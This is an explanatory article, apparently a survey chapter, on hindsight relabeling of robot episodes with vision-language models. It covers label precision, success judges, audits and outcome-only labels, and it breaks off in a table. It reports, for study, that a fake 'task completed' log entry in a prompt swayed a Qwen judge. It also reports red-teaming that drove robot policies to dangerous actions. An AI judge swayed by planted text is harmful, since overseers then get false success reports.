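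The second step is to score candidate sentences for all 80,000 episodes. There were 18,719 candidates, about half from the annotators and half from the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had no access to the images, and its prompt encouraged made-up details, such as turning "pick up the orange" into "retrieve the orange from the sink". The idea was that CLIP would give this sentence a low score if there was no sink in the picture. With $d$ for the similarity between a sentence $\ell$ and the frames $(s_0, s_T)$, and $\alpha$ for a constant that controls how sharply the scores separate, the probability of a sentence is

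$$P(\ell \mid s_0, s_T) = \frac{\exp\left(d(\ell, s_0, s_T)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{\ell'} \exp\left(d(\ell', s_0, s_T)/\alpha\right)},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The relabeler can either keep the $k$ best sentences for every episode or keep only those with a probability of at least $p$. The cutoff $p$ allows a form of abstention, since an episode in which no sentence scores well gets no new label. With $p = 0.2$, DIAL produced 38,516 labels, so more than half of the episodes got none.

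The third step is behavior cloning on the original commands, the human descriptions and the selected sentences together. Xiao and colleagues tested the resulting policies on 60 instructions that appeared in none of the training sets, with 80 trials per policy:

| Labels used in training | Spatial | Rephrased | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions only | 30.0% | 40.0% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
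| Original commands only | 38.0% | 40.0% | 15.4% | 33.8% |
| Both | 46.0% | 60.0% | 15.4% | 42.5% |
| Both, plus DIAL's selections | 68.0% | 66.7% | 30.8% | 60.0% |

Spatial instructions refer to positions, as in "pick the can in the middle". Rephrased instructions describe a familiar task in new words, such as "lift the yellow rectangle". Semantic instructions ask for something the original commands did not cover, such as moving a bag away from the other objects. Spatial instructions improved the most, which makes sense because the original commands rarely distinguished objects by position. With 80 trials, the overall improvement from 42.5% to 60.0% is probably real. The semantic improvement is much less certain, since it appears to be an increase from two to four successes in 13 trials.

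The sentences helped only when they fit the images. The team also tried swapping words for synonyms, using GPT-3's rewrites without checking them against the images, and adding random noise to the sentence vectors. Overall success with these methods was between 27.5% and 33.8%, in each case lower than with nothing added.

Many of DIAL's labels were false, though. Human raters checked the selections for 50 episodes and judged 68.8% of the labels true at a cutoff of $p = 0.2$. If that sample is representative, the best policy trained on about 12,000 false labels. A looser cutoff of 0.1 gave 128,422 labels, of which 61.9% were true, and the policy's success fell to 40.0%. A stricter cutoff of 0.3 gave 17,013 labels, of which 76.0% were true, and success was 56.3%. That is three fewer successes in 80 trials than at 0.2, too small a difference to show which of the two cutoffs is better.

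Because each sentence comes from a fixed list, a typical mistake is a description that mostly fits but includes a detail from another scene. In one episode, the robot put a green can in a white bowl. The two highest-ranked sentences were true, but the third wrongly described the can as "close to the water bottle". A cutoff of 0.2 would have removed the second sentence, even though it was true, because its probability was only 0.14. Its probability was low partly because the probabilities must add up to one, so several good paraphrases on the list split the probability between them, and each looks less certain than it would alone.

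DIAL needs its human labels for fine-tuning CLIP as well as for the list. Without the fine-tuning, CLIP's labels were much less accurate. CLIP also did much worse when the team trained it from random weights on the robot data alone. The method therefore needs both a model trained on internet images and some descriptions from the robot's surroundings.

### Flamingo: letting the model write

Sumers and colleagues did not use the list and, in their simplest experiments, used no human labels for relabeling. They relabeled with Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter VLM, and their agent acted in a simulated house full of everyday objects. They first trained the agent to copy recordings of people, after removing every recording that mentioned a word they planned to teach. The agent could then lift things but didn't know what "plane" meant.

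The agent collected about 10,000 episodes under the instruction "Lift an object". The team then gave Flamingo the last image of each episode and asked, "What is this object?" A program put "Lift a" in front of each answer, and the resulting sentences served as instructions in a second round of behavior cloning. To save computing time, the team used only the last five seconds of each episode.

Before this second round, the agent lifted the right one of ten objects 7.1% of the time, slightly less than the 10% expected from a random choice. Afterwards it succeeded 64.4% of the time. With oracle labels it reached 97.9%, so the episodes contained nearly everything needed to learn the names, and the remaining gap came from Flamingo's labels. The table compares this result with the other things the team taught:

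| What the agent had to learn | Before | After, with Flamingo's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Names of ten objects | 7.1% | 64.4% |
| Names of five objects in changing colors | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Colors of the same five objects | 18.4% | 80.6% |
| Food or toy, no examples in the prompt | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Food or toy, examples of all ten objects | 46.0% | 84.7% |
| A user who likes food and dislikes toys | about 50% | 76.7% |
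| A user with arbitrary likes and dislikes | about 50% | 64.2% |

The rows on names and colors come from the same set of episodes. For the colors, the team added one word to the prompt and asked "What color is this object?" The name and the color are both true of the episode, and the question determines which one becomes the label. DIAL instead ranks every sentence on its list by how well it fits the episode, so getting only color labels would require changing the list.

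Flamingo's sentences were often strange. Only 54.7% contained the object's usual name, and one of the more common answers was "it is a cube that is a child of the camera". A programmer might describe an object in a graphics engine this way, and the simulator did draw a cube around some objects. It also drew a yellow ray when the agent was holding something, which probably explains answers like "It is a laser sword." In a sample of 300 episodes, Flamingo labeled every basketball correctly but only 14% of the carrots. The agent still learned all ten names to some degree, partly because many of the wrong labels didn't name anything it was later asked to lift.

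The food and toy experiment failed at first because Flamingo labeled too many objects as toys. Half of the ten objects were food, but when Flamingo was prompted to classify an object as food or a toy, its output was "its a toy" or "it is a toy" in about 87% of the episodes. Other outputs included "its a toy but its also food". Computer-generated bananas look like toy bananas, so these are reasonable descriptions of the image. But they are poor training labels, because a user who asks for food in this house means the bananas.

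Examples in the prompt mostly fixed this. With three labeled images each of carrots and robots, success rose to 73.3%. Adding lemons and dice raised it to 82.8%, although the prompt still had no examples of the other six objects. Further examples made little difference. Flamingo seems to have already learned the categories and needed only examples of how they applied to these pictures.

Arbitrary preferences were harder for Flamingo to label. The prompt stated that a user called John Doe liked robots, planes, carrots, lemons and bananas, and it included examples of all ten objects with the correct answers. About 71% of the resulting labels were right, compared with 91% when the preferences matched the division between food and toys. The agent scored 64.2%, only about 14 points better than guessing. Flamingo could use a category defined in the prompt, but much less reliably than one that appeared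 in its training data.

These experiments taught the agent which object to lift. It had already learned from people how to lift, and about 97% of the episodes ended with it holding an object. The team discarded the rest. The labels therefore gave a more specific version of a vague instruction the agent had already followed, and did not turn failed attempts into useful examples.

### Is it better to select or to write?

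Sumers and colleagues directly compared Flamingo with OWL-ViT, a model that finds objects in images. They gave OWL-ViT the list of ten object names and used its most confident answer as the label. It named the right object in 7.2% of the 300 sampled episodes, while Flamingo did so in 54.8% without a list. OWL-ViT produced only four of the ten names, and nearly half of its answers were "table".

This comparison is only weak evidence against choosing labels from a list in general. OWL-ViT worked normally on real photographs, and Sumers and colleagues suspect that the simulator's graphics caused the problem. DIAL's results suggest that fine-tuning on a few thousand human labels might have helped a lot, but this comparison included no such fine-tuning. The two models also differ in size and training, so the gap can't be attributed to the list alone.

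The better choice probably depends on what users will ask for. If a robot has to learn twenty known tasks, a list keeps every label in the right vocabulary, and a cutoff can exclude doubtful labels. If the useful descriptions are hard to predict, a list is limiting. DIAL had to add more than 9,000 sentences from GPT-3 to its list, and even then, about 86% of the sentences that its scoring selected came from the human annotators.

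Xu and colleagues have a VLM write a sentence about a failed robot episode and give it a list of the objects in the scene. The sentence can mention only the objects on the list, but the rest of the wording is open.

### From successful episodes to failed ones

After a successful demonstration, a relabeler can build on the original command. After a failure, it has to find out what happened without that help. The episode may also show nothing worth describing. Here is how the methods differ in this respect:

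| Method | Episodes | What training uses as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated play (2020) | Unscripted recordings by people | Later images, plus some human descriptions |
| DIAL (2022) | Successful demonstrations | Original commands, plus selected sentences |
| Flamingo labels (2023) | Successful lifts under a vague instruction | More specific sentences |
| SOAR (2024) | Robot attempts that a VLM judged successful | Later images from the same attempt |
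| OIR (2025) | All of an agent's attempts in a game | Sentences from a language model |
| Learning from Hindsight (2026) | Failed robot attempts | Sentences from a VLM |

SOAR shows what can go wrong when the data come from a robot's own attempts. In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) let five robot arms practice on tabletops for several weeks. They wrote a list of possible tasks for each scene. The VLM CogVLM determined which tasks made sense at that moment, for example by checking whether the block was still outside the bowl. After each attempt, CogVLM judged from the last image whether the robot had succeeded. The robots made 30,582 attempts, and CogVLM judged about a third of them successful.

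SOAR relabels attempts with images instead of words. An image-editing model turns the instruction into a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy tries to reach that picture. In training, the policy's goals are images that the robot reached later in the same attempt, so they are correct whatever the robot was trying to do. SOAR trained only on attempts that CogVLM had judged successful, which kept the practice on useful tasks. The average success rate over ten scenes rose from 28% to 57%.

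Zhou and colleagues also trained an ordinary language-conditioned policy on the same attempts, using the commanded instructions as labels. Many of those labels were false. In a hand-checked sample of 546 attempts, CogVLM identified every real success, but 37% of the attempts it classified as successful were failures. On six tasks, the language-conditioned policy had a success rate of 32% after training on data from the same scene and 28% after training on data from all ten scenes, compared with 58% and 65% for SOAR's policy.

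Zhou and colleagues conclude that image goals make much better use of the robot's own data, but their figures support this less clearly than they seem to. Before training on the new data, SOAR's policy already succeeded on 33% of attempts at these tasks, while the policy with sentences succeeded on 0%. SOAR's policy then gained 25 points with data from one scene and 32 points with all the new data, while the policy with sentences gained 32 and 28 points. Most of the final difference therefore existed before the new data was added. The figures do favor image goals in that only SOAR's policy improved more with all the data than with data from one scene.

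The team also tried DIAL's method on this kind of data. They fine-tuned CLIP on an existing set of labeled robot demonstrations, used it to label all the attempts from one scene, and trained a policy on those labels. The policy failed completely on both test tasks, putting a green block in a bowl and taking it out. SOAR's policy succeeded 80% and 70% of the time. The policy that used the commanded instructions is a more informative comparison because it had the same kind of network, and it succeeded 50% and 40% of the time. Zhou and colleagues blame the quality of CLIP's labels. That seems likely, since the labeled demonstrations came from other scenes, whereas DIAL's annotators had described the same kitchen. But CLIP also had to label the failed attempts, which the other policies left out, so it isn't clear how much of the poor performance came from them and how much from the change of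 scene.

OIR, the method in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, trains an agent in Craftax-Classic, a game where it collects materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A program turns each step into text that lists what the agent is facing, what is nearby, what it carries and how healthy it is. The language model Qwen3-8B then reads the text of the whole episode and answers the question "What instruction is this trajectory following?" The model does this for every episode, whether or not the agent followed its original instruction.

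OIR also replaces the environment's test for success. The same text model turns the instruction and each step into vectors, and the agent counts as successful when their similarity exceeds a threshold. The instructions that Qwen3-8B writes go into a small buffer, from which OIR draws the agent's next commands, favoring those the agent completes only some of the time. Hindsight labels therefore also determine what the agent practices next, unlike in DIAL or the Flamingo experiments.

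After 10 million steps, the agent could complete about 10 of the game's 22 standard tasks at least occasionally, and its average success rate was 33.1%. Agents trained in other ways completed fewer than four. OIR's advantage probably came from practicing a wider range of easier instructions. It can't have come from more accurate rewards, because one of the other agents received perfectly accurate rewards from the game for the standard tasks. That agent did better than OIR's on one task, "wake up", succeeding 90.5% of the time. The OIR paper suggests that its agent partly forgot tasks that rarely came up, because the buffer held only 10 instructions.

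OIR's success doesn't carry over directly to robots. Its relabeler reads an exact written account of the episode, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to get from video. Even with that account, Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote inaccurate instructions. OIR compensates by adding instructions from hand-written rules, but the main comparisons don't separate the effect of the rules from that of the language model. The threshold had a large effect. A low one gave the agent more rewards early on, but some were for tasks it had only partly done.

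Xu and colleagues study the harder case, in which the VLM has only video of a robot's failures and a list of objects. A VLM asked to describe a failed attempt will usually produce an instruction even if the robot only moved by accident, so their relabeler can also answer that nothing worth labeling happened.

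## Finding and limiting false descriptions

Letting a relabeler answer "nothing happened" removes some false labels, but one that works from video will still write others, and these vary widely in how much harm they do. Suppose a robot picks up an orange carrot, carries it toward a bowl and drops it on the table just short of the bowl. Its users will ask for carrots, pears and other food, so "lift the orange carrot" would be a good label. The table shows five ways to get the label wrong.

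| Kind of error | Label | What the policy learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "Lift the laser pointer" | Little that matters, since nobody will ask for a laser pointer |
| Wrong, but on the list of tasks | "Lift the pear" | To fetch a carrot when someone asks for a pear |
| Partly right | "Lift the red carrot" | The right meaning of "carrot" and the wrong meaning of "red" |
| Invented event | "Open the drawer" | To make movements that have nothing to do with the instruction |
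| False success | "Put the carrot in the bowl" | To let go of the carrot too early |

### When more accurate labels train a worse agent

Sumers and colleagues found that a relabeler can become more accurate while the agent it trains gets worse. Their agent lifted the correct one of ten objects 64.4% of the time, although only 54.7% of the Flamingo labels it was trained on included the object's usual name. After the team added 32 example images with correct answers to Flamingo's prompt, three or four for each object, label accuracy rose to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell to 52.9%.

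The examples changed how Flamingo answered when an image was hard to interpret. Without them, its answers included "it is a cube that is used to measure the size of an object" and "It is a bottle of beer." With them, it labeled the same two images "chair" and "carrot". Flamingo now almost always answered with one of the ten names, so its mistakes were usually wrong names from that list instead of irrelevant answers. When it couldn't recognize the object the agent was holding, it often named something in the background.

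Label accuracy is the share of all relabeled episodes whose label is correct. Label precision leaves out the irrelevant labels and gives the share of correct ones among the rest. Here is an invented example with 100 episodes and two relabelers:

| | Right | Wrong | Irrelevant | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeler A | 55 | 10 | 35 | 55% | 55/65 = 85% |
| Relabeler B | 77 | 23 | 0 | 77% | 77/100 = 77% |

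Relabeler B provides 22 more correct examples than A, but also 13 more wrong ones. To see why the wrong ones can outweigh the rest, consider what behavior cloning does with an instruction $w$, such as "lift a pear". The policy learns to copy a mixture of everything that happened in the episodes with that label. The share of a behavior $b$ in the mixture is

$$P(b \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid b)\,P(b)}{\sum_{b'} P(w \mid b')\,P(b')},$$

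where $P(b)$ is how often the behavior occurs and $P(w \mid b)$ is how often the relabeler gives it the label $w$. For the correct behavior, this share is the precision of the label. An episode with the label "lift a bottle of beer" doesn't enter the mixture for any instruction that users give. It can still have some effect, because one network handles all the instructions, but the effect seems to be small.

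Sumers and colleagues measured this with four sets of labels, one from each prompt and a filtered version of each. They computed precision, accuracy and the retrained agent's success rate for each object in each set, for 40 data points in all. They fitted a linear regression that allowed for some objects being harder than others. The coefficient was 1.44 for precision and 0.16 for accuracy, so 10 more percentage points of precision were associated with about 14 more points of success, while 10 more points of accuracy were associated with less than 2. The nine-to-one ratio is less certain than the paper's very small p-values suggest, since all 40 data points come from four trained agents and one VLM.

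The filtered sets left out the half of the labels that Flamingo was least confident in. With the examples in the prompt, filtering raised the agent's success rate from 52.9% to 78.6%, the best result of the four, although the agent had half as many episodes to learn from. Without the examples, success rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%. The examples had made the mistakes more harmful but also easier to find, because nearly all the correct labels had high confidence.

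The wording of the answers may explain the difference. Without examples, Flamingo's labels included "a basketball", "it is a basketball" and "its a basketball". Such phrasings can split the probability between them, as with the paraphrases on DIAL's list. The examples gave Flamingo one standard answer per object.

### When mostly false labels still work

An experiment by Cideron and colleagues seems to point the other way. To find out how much error the agent in HIGhER's grid world could tolerate, they started with correct labels from a program and gave each of the four attributes (shade, size, color and type) a fixed probability of changing to another value. When that probability is one half, the chance that a whole label is correct is

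$$0.5^4 = 0.0625,$$

or about 6%. The agent still reached 80% of the performance of an agent with perfect labels. Even when each attribute changed 80% of the time, so that only about one label in 600 was entirely correct, the agent did better than without relabeling.

Nearly all of these false labels described some other object that the agent might have to fetch, so label precision was very low too. The agent could learn from them because most were partly right and the errors were random. Suppose the grid has six equally common colors. If the color in a label changes half the time, half of the objects with the label "blue" are blue, and each of the other five colors accounts for 10%. Blue is still the most common color under that label, so the agent can learn what the word means with enough episodes. At the 80% noise level, the figures would be 20% for blue and 16% for each of the others,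 so blue would still be the most common, but only slightly. The agent also didn't need the full description, since 1.7 attributes were enough on average to pick out the correct object.

Flamingo's mistakes depended on an object's appearance and background, so they tended to repeat. If a relabeler mistakes most carrots for pears, "pear" will be the most common label for a carrot however many episodes the robot collects. More data averages out random errors but not repeated ones. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and an error rate alone doesn't distinguish random errors from repeated ones.

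HIGhER's simulator may also have helped. If it checked the new labels in the noise test, many of the false ones would have served as correct examples of failure. A robot that can't reliably check its labels wouldn't have this protection.

### How well current models describe robot video

Models newer than Flamingo (2022) are much better at recognizing everyday objects, but they still have trouble describing what a robot did with them. *FineVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 videos from ten robot datasets. People had checked a detailed description of each video, and these descriptions were split into 11,631 separate facts. On 1,030 questions about the videos, GPT-5.4 answered 60.2% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.6%. Both identified who or what was acting, such as the left or right arm, 84.6% of the time. They did much worse on the path and orientation of a movement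 (53.1% and 51.7%) and on how things were arranged at the end (59.9% and 58.8%).

Many of these questions concern details that a hindsight instruction can leave out. For example, "Put the tape in the bowl" is accurate whichever direction the gripper approached the tape from. The final arrangement is harder to leave out, because most instructions for moving an object include where it should end up.

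The team also had the models write their own descriptions, which is closer to what a relabeler does. They wrote one set with the robot's original instruction in the prompt and another with only the video. In the table, consistency is agreement with the known facts, and coverage reflects how many of those facts the description includes. An anti-hallucination score of 100 would mean that the model invented no actions.

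| Model | Prompt | Consistency | Coverage | Anti-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | With instruction | 79.5 | 72.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Video only | 73.8 | 66.8 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With instruction | 79.9 | 62.7 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Video only | 75.7 | 58.5 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | With instruction | 75.2 | 58.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Video only | 67.4 | 54.3 | 71.6 |
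| Qwen3.5, fine-tuned by the team | With instruction | 82.1 | 72.7 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3.5, fine-tuned by the team | Video only | 80.4 | 71.5 | 94.8 |

The video-only scores are the better guide to how well a model describes failed episodes, because the original instruction doesn't provide part of the answer there. Qwen3-VL-Plus invented many more actions without the instruction, which suggests that its good score with the instruction came partly from the text. The fine-tuned model, trained on about 47,000 human-checked descriptions, hardly depended on the instruction.

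Label accuracy also varies with the kind of event. In *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026), annotators checked a VLM's labels on videos of people handling objects. They found 96.4% of 500 "grasp" labels correct, but only 82.4% of 500 "move" labels. Accuracy could be different for videos of robot grippers.

### Successes that did not happen

To describe a failed attempt, a relabeler has to determine how far the robot got. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on the related task of deciding, from an instruction and a recording, whether a robot's attempt had succeeded. The 2,197 attempts came from 14 public sources, and three quarters of the failures had occurred naturally. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

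Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. On assembly tasks, where the outcome can depend on whether two parts are in contact, no model scored above 0.60.

When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to label the attempt a success. Gemini 3 Flash labeled 18 of 30 staged kitchen failures as successes, and 13 in a later run with settings meant to reduce randomness. Gemma labeled 8 as successes in the main test. Because the results vary this much, the 30 videos don't give a precise general rate of false successes, but they do show that the rate can be very high for a model with good overall scores.

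Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's reasoning to see what had gone wrong. Gemma usually detected when a robot had moved the wrong object, but it often missed a slipping grasp, a gripper that had closed on nothing or an object in the wrong place. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, the gripper seems to be holding some grapes when viewed from one camera angle, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma labeled both videos "success". The team read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed procedure, so these are impressions rather than measured rates.

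If the impressions are right, VLMs are fairly well suited to some hindsight labels. They tend to notice mistakes such as a robot putting the tape in the bowl instead of the green container. They are less suited to near misses, such as a carrot that lands beside the bowl.

Flamingo's figure of 54.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model will misname an object. The finding about precision probably still applies, because a false success usually names something that users will ask for, which makes it a wrong label rather than an irrelevant one. The error is also likely to repeat, since a model that can't detect whether a gripper has closed on an object in one video will have the same trouble in the next. However, newer models may do better, and the finding comes from one VLM in one simulated house. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a recent model on a real robot.

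Errors in judging success can prevent a robot from learning. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a robot arm to put a toy monkey on a towel. The policy's success rate started at 5%. It rose to 75% when a person provided the rewards, but only to 10% when the rewards came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google trained for robotics. With a smaller model trained specifically to provide rewards, also from *RoboReward*, it rose to 50%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the gap between 10% and 75% is too large to be chance. In simulated tasks, more accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. These experiments tested rewards for the commanded instruction, but errors in scoring episodes under a hindsight instruction could harm learning in the same way.

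Lee and colleagues used hindsight relabeling in reverse to train their own model. Their data contained few failures, so they paired successful videos with instructions that the robot had followed only partly or not at all. They also cut some videos off before the robot had finished. Without these artificial failures, the average error of a smaller version of the model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale.

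### Object lists and abstention

The easiest check is to list the scene's objects in the relabeler's prompt. This discourages the VLM from naming things that aren't there and keeps names consistent, so that the same object isn't a mug in one episode and a cup in the next. But someone has to supply the list, and if it leaves out an object, the relabeler may name a different one instead. The list also doesn't show which object the robot touched. It may even turn irrelevant labels into wrong ones, as Flamingo's examples did.

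A list therefore works best together with abstention. Xu and colleagues use both and also let the judge answer "unsure". Learning slowed when they removed any of the three. Abstention helps most when the labeler would otherwise invent an event, for example when the gripper only hovered near a mug.

It fails when a model answers despite grounds for doubt. In one FailBench video, a toy ends up at the opening of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning includes the question of whether the toy is in the drawer or only at the opening, but concludes that the robot succeeded without resolving it.

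The robot's own sensors can supply evidence that a camera misses. A gripper that closes all the way, for example, is probably holding nothing. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025) adds the robot's joint angles and the position of its hand to the prompt and reports more accurate captions.

However, written information can also override what the images show. In an example from *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a robot has to pass a pen from its left arm to its right, but the right arm never takes it. From the images alone, a Qwen model correctly answered that the attempt was going badly. The model changed its answer when the prompt also included a fake log entry marking the task as completed. A relabeler can still use measurements such as joint angles, but it is safer to leave out text that contains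 a conclusion.

The robot's own report of success isn't a safe substitute for a VLM either. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), 397 of the 1,000 simulated episodes flagged as successes were failures. That share reflects how the researchers built the dataset, so it is weak evidence of how often robots make such mistakes in practice.

### A separate judge

A judge receives the video and the proposed label, and decides whether the robot did what the label describes. How much this helps depends on how many of the labels are already true. Suppose 80 out of 100 labels are true, and the judge is right 77% of the time for both true and false labels. It will accept about 62 true labels and 5 false ones, so the share of true labels rises from 80% to 93%. If only 10 of the 100 labels are true, the same judge will accept about 8 true labels and 21 false ones, so most of the accepted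 labels will be false.

This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the relabeler's. If both make the same mistakes, the judge might accept all 20 false labels in the first example while still rejecting some true ones. Only 76% of the accepted labels would then be true, which is worse than having no judge. This is a real risk for Xu and colleagues, who use the same VLM to relabel and to judge.

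Using a different model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much different models' errors overlap. Based on their figures, Gemma was wrong on an estimated 40% of the attempts that Gemini 3 Flash got wrong, compared with about 24% of all attempts. Both models come from Google, but GPT-4o's errors also overlapped with Gemini's more than chance would predict. A majority vote of the three strongest models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best of them alone. On the assembly tasks, the majority vote scored only 0.55.

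*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) compared ways of judging hindsight labels for text-based agents that use websites. Human raters considered 5.9% of accepted labels invalid when one model had approved them, 4.4% when one model had to approve each label in two runs, and 2.9% when two different models had to agree. This order would be expected if a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. But the difference between 5.9% and 2.9% is 10 invalid labels out of 169 versus 4 out of 137, which could be chance.

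Showing the judge only the relevant part of the image can modestly improve its accuracy. Navasardyan and colleagues had a VLM mark the area that would show whether the robot had succeeded, such as the inside of a bowl, and then gave the judge only that area. Gemini's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The change corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

A judge trained on attempts by the same kind of robot can do much better. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) fine-tuned a VLM on about 52,600 episode records and reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from one model of robot arm. The advantage disappeared on episodes from other labs and robots, where the judge scored a random success above a random failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the VLM without fine-tuning. On the familiar arm, the judge's figure was 99.3%. In FailBench, all five models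 fine-tuned to detect failures scored lower than the general models they started from, though two were almost level. A lab with enough labeled attempts from its own robot should probably train a judge on them, while one without such data may do better with a general VLM.

### Confidence cutoffs

A model that answers "yes" may have given "yes" a probability of 55% or 99%. *VLAW* (2026) found that its VLM judge approved too many failed attempts when asked only for a yes or no. Counting an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" was above 80% substantially reduced the number of false successes.

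Ding's results show a similar benefit. A confidence filter reduced the share of invalid labels from 15.0% to 2.9% and raised the agent's success rate on web tasks from 22.3% to 26.5%. But human raters judged 12 out of 31 rejected labels to be valid. Discarding valid labels matters little when a simulator can produce thousands more episodes overnight, but it matters more when each episode takes a minute on a real robot.

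A cutoff can't remove mistakes that the VLM makes with high confidence. It can also change which tasks the robot practices. If the VLM recognizes basketballs more easily than carrots, a single cutoff may keep most of the basketball episodes but few of the carrot episodes. The remaining labels would be more accurate on average, but the robot would learn little about carrots. Counting the remaining labels for each instruction reveals this problem, and a separate cutoff for each instruction can reduce it.

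### The hand audit

After the automatic checks, someone still has to find out how many false labels are left. In a hand audit, people compare a random sample of the accepted labels with the videos. If they find 20 false labels in a sample of 200, the estimated error rate is 10%, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.04.$$

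The true rate is therefore probably between about 6% and 14%. That is precise enough to distinguish a good relabeler from a bad one, but not to show that a new prompt has reduced the error rate from 10% to 8%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. If the auditors find no false labels in 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The overall rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose the sample covers ten instructions with 20 labels each, and 20 of the 200 labels are false. A policy can probably tolerate two false labels per instruction, but if all 20 are for "put the peg in the hole", it will learn that task entirely from failures. Auditors should record the instruction and the kind of error for each false label. They should also check a smaller sample of rejected labels to estimate how many good ones the checks wrongly reject.

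Auditors also make mistakes. *NextMe-800* (2026), a dataset of video from wearable cameras, had four people check a sample of its captions. About 20% of the captions they saw were deliberately added false ones. One annotator caught so few of these that *NextMe-800* excluded that person's ratings. The same method would work for robot labels and would add only some viewing time.

Auditors can't see what the video doesn't show. If a peg looks fully inserted from every camera but sits a millimeter too high, they will probably approve the label, as the VLM did. Force sensors might catch such cases. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the models only the images and the instruction, so their results don't show how much these signals would help.

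## Descriptions that leave out how the result was reached

An outcome-only label gives the end result of an episode and leaves out the route, manner and side effects. For example, "Put the cup on the shelf" is true of an episode in which the arm knocked over a vase on the way. An auditor who checks by hand only whether labels are true will approve this one, but it can still teach the robot unwanted behavior.

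Some relabelers can hardly describe how a result was reached because they receive only the end of the episode. The network in HIGhER generates its sentence from the final state. Sumers and colleagues showed Flamingo only the last image of each episode. They list this as a limitation and suggest that a VLM could label whole videos to teach tasks that extend over time. The relabeler of Xu and colleagues receives the whole video, but it is prompted to write fewer than 20 words about what the gripper touched and where things ended up, and the scoring prompt ties success to the last frame.

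### The cup and the vase

Suppose a robot has made 100 attempts that ended with the cup on the shelf, all from similar starting positions with a vase in the way. The arm went around the vase in 70 of them and knocked it over in the other 30. The relabeler gives all 100 the label "put the cup on the shelf", which is true of every attempt.

Both behaviors get this label every time, so the mixture that behavior cloning copies has the original proportions:

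$$P(\text{hit the vase} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.7} = 0.3.$$

A policy that copies these episodes will knock the vase over about 30% of the time. Collecting 10,000 episodes in the same proportions won't change that. A user can't avoid it by rewording the instruction, because the instructions in the training data don't correlate with the route. Reinforcement learning also fails to distinguish between the routes if the reward depends only on where the cup ends up.

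The 30% figure assumes that the policy reproduces the whole range of recorded behavior. A policy that predicts a single average movement could do worse. If half of the careful episodes pass the vase on the left and half on the right, the average path hits it. In *π0.7*, a paper on Physical Intelligence's general-purpose robot policy, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of averaging when the training data contain different strategies.

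The table shows what changes when the labels include the means:

| Labels | Instruction from the user | Episodes with that label | Share that hit the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | "Put the cup on the shelf" | 100 | 30% |
| Result and means | "Put the cup on the shelf, going around the vase" | 70 | 0% |
| Result and means | "Put the cup on the shelf, knocking over the vase" | 30 | 100% |
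| Result and means, but the relabeler misses 6 of the 30 falls | "Put the cup on the shelf, going around the vase" | 76 | 8% |
| Means only for the careless episodes | "Put the cup on the shelf" | 70 | 0% |

If every label includes how the robot did the task, users have to ask it to be careful. A plain "put the cup on the shelf" would match neither label exactly, and the policy might mix the two behaviors. The labeling in the last row avoids this by describing how the task was done only when a user would not expect it to be done that way. The relabeler then has to judge what people take for granted, which is easy when a vase is at risk but harder when a tabletop gets scraped.

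Discarding the 30 careless episodes would also bring the share down to zero, but it would remove examples of how to grasp a cup and reach a shelf, which a robot with few successes may need.

### Why failed attempts are likely to be more careless

Someone demonstrating a task usually steers around a vase without being asked, and many datasets, including DIAL's, leave out demonstrations that went wrong. A policy's failed attempts are not filtered this way, and careless movement may even be why they failed. If the arm hits the vase and drops the cup on the table, a relabeler can truthfully write "move the cup to the table", and the collision enters the training data as part of a success.

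*RedVLA* (2026), which searches for situations that make robot policies behave dangerously, has several examples of this kind. One robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but the open bottom drawer blocked its way. It hardly moved while pressing with more than 100 newtons of force, about the weight of a ten-kilogram object. Another struggled to grip a package of cream cheese and struck the table several times. A third turned on a stove and placed a book on the burner. Because the paper deliberately looked for dangerous behavior, these examples don't show how often it happens in ordinary practice.

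### What a label can leave out

Some omissions are a matter of choice, since the relabeler could have seen the missing detail in the video. Others would need different evidence.

| Left out | Example | Does video show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Whether the arm went around the vase or over it | Usually, if the cameras cover the whole path |
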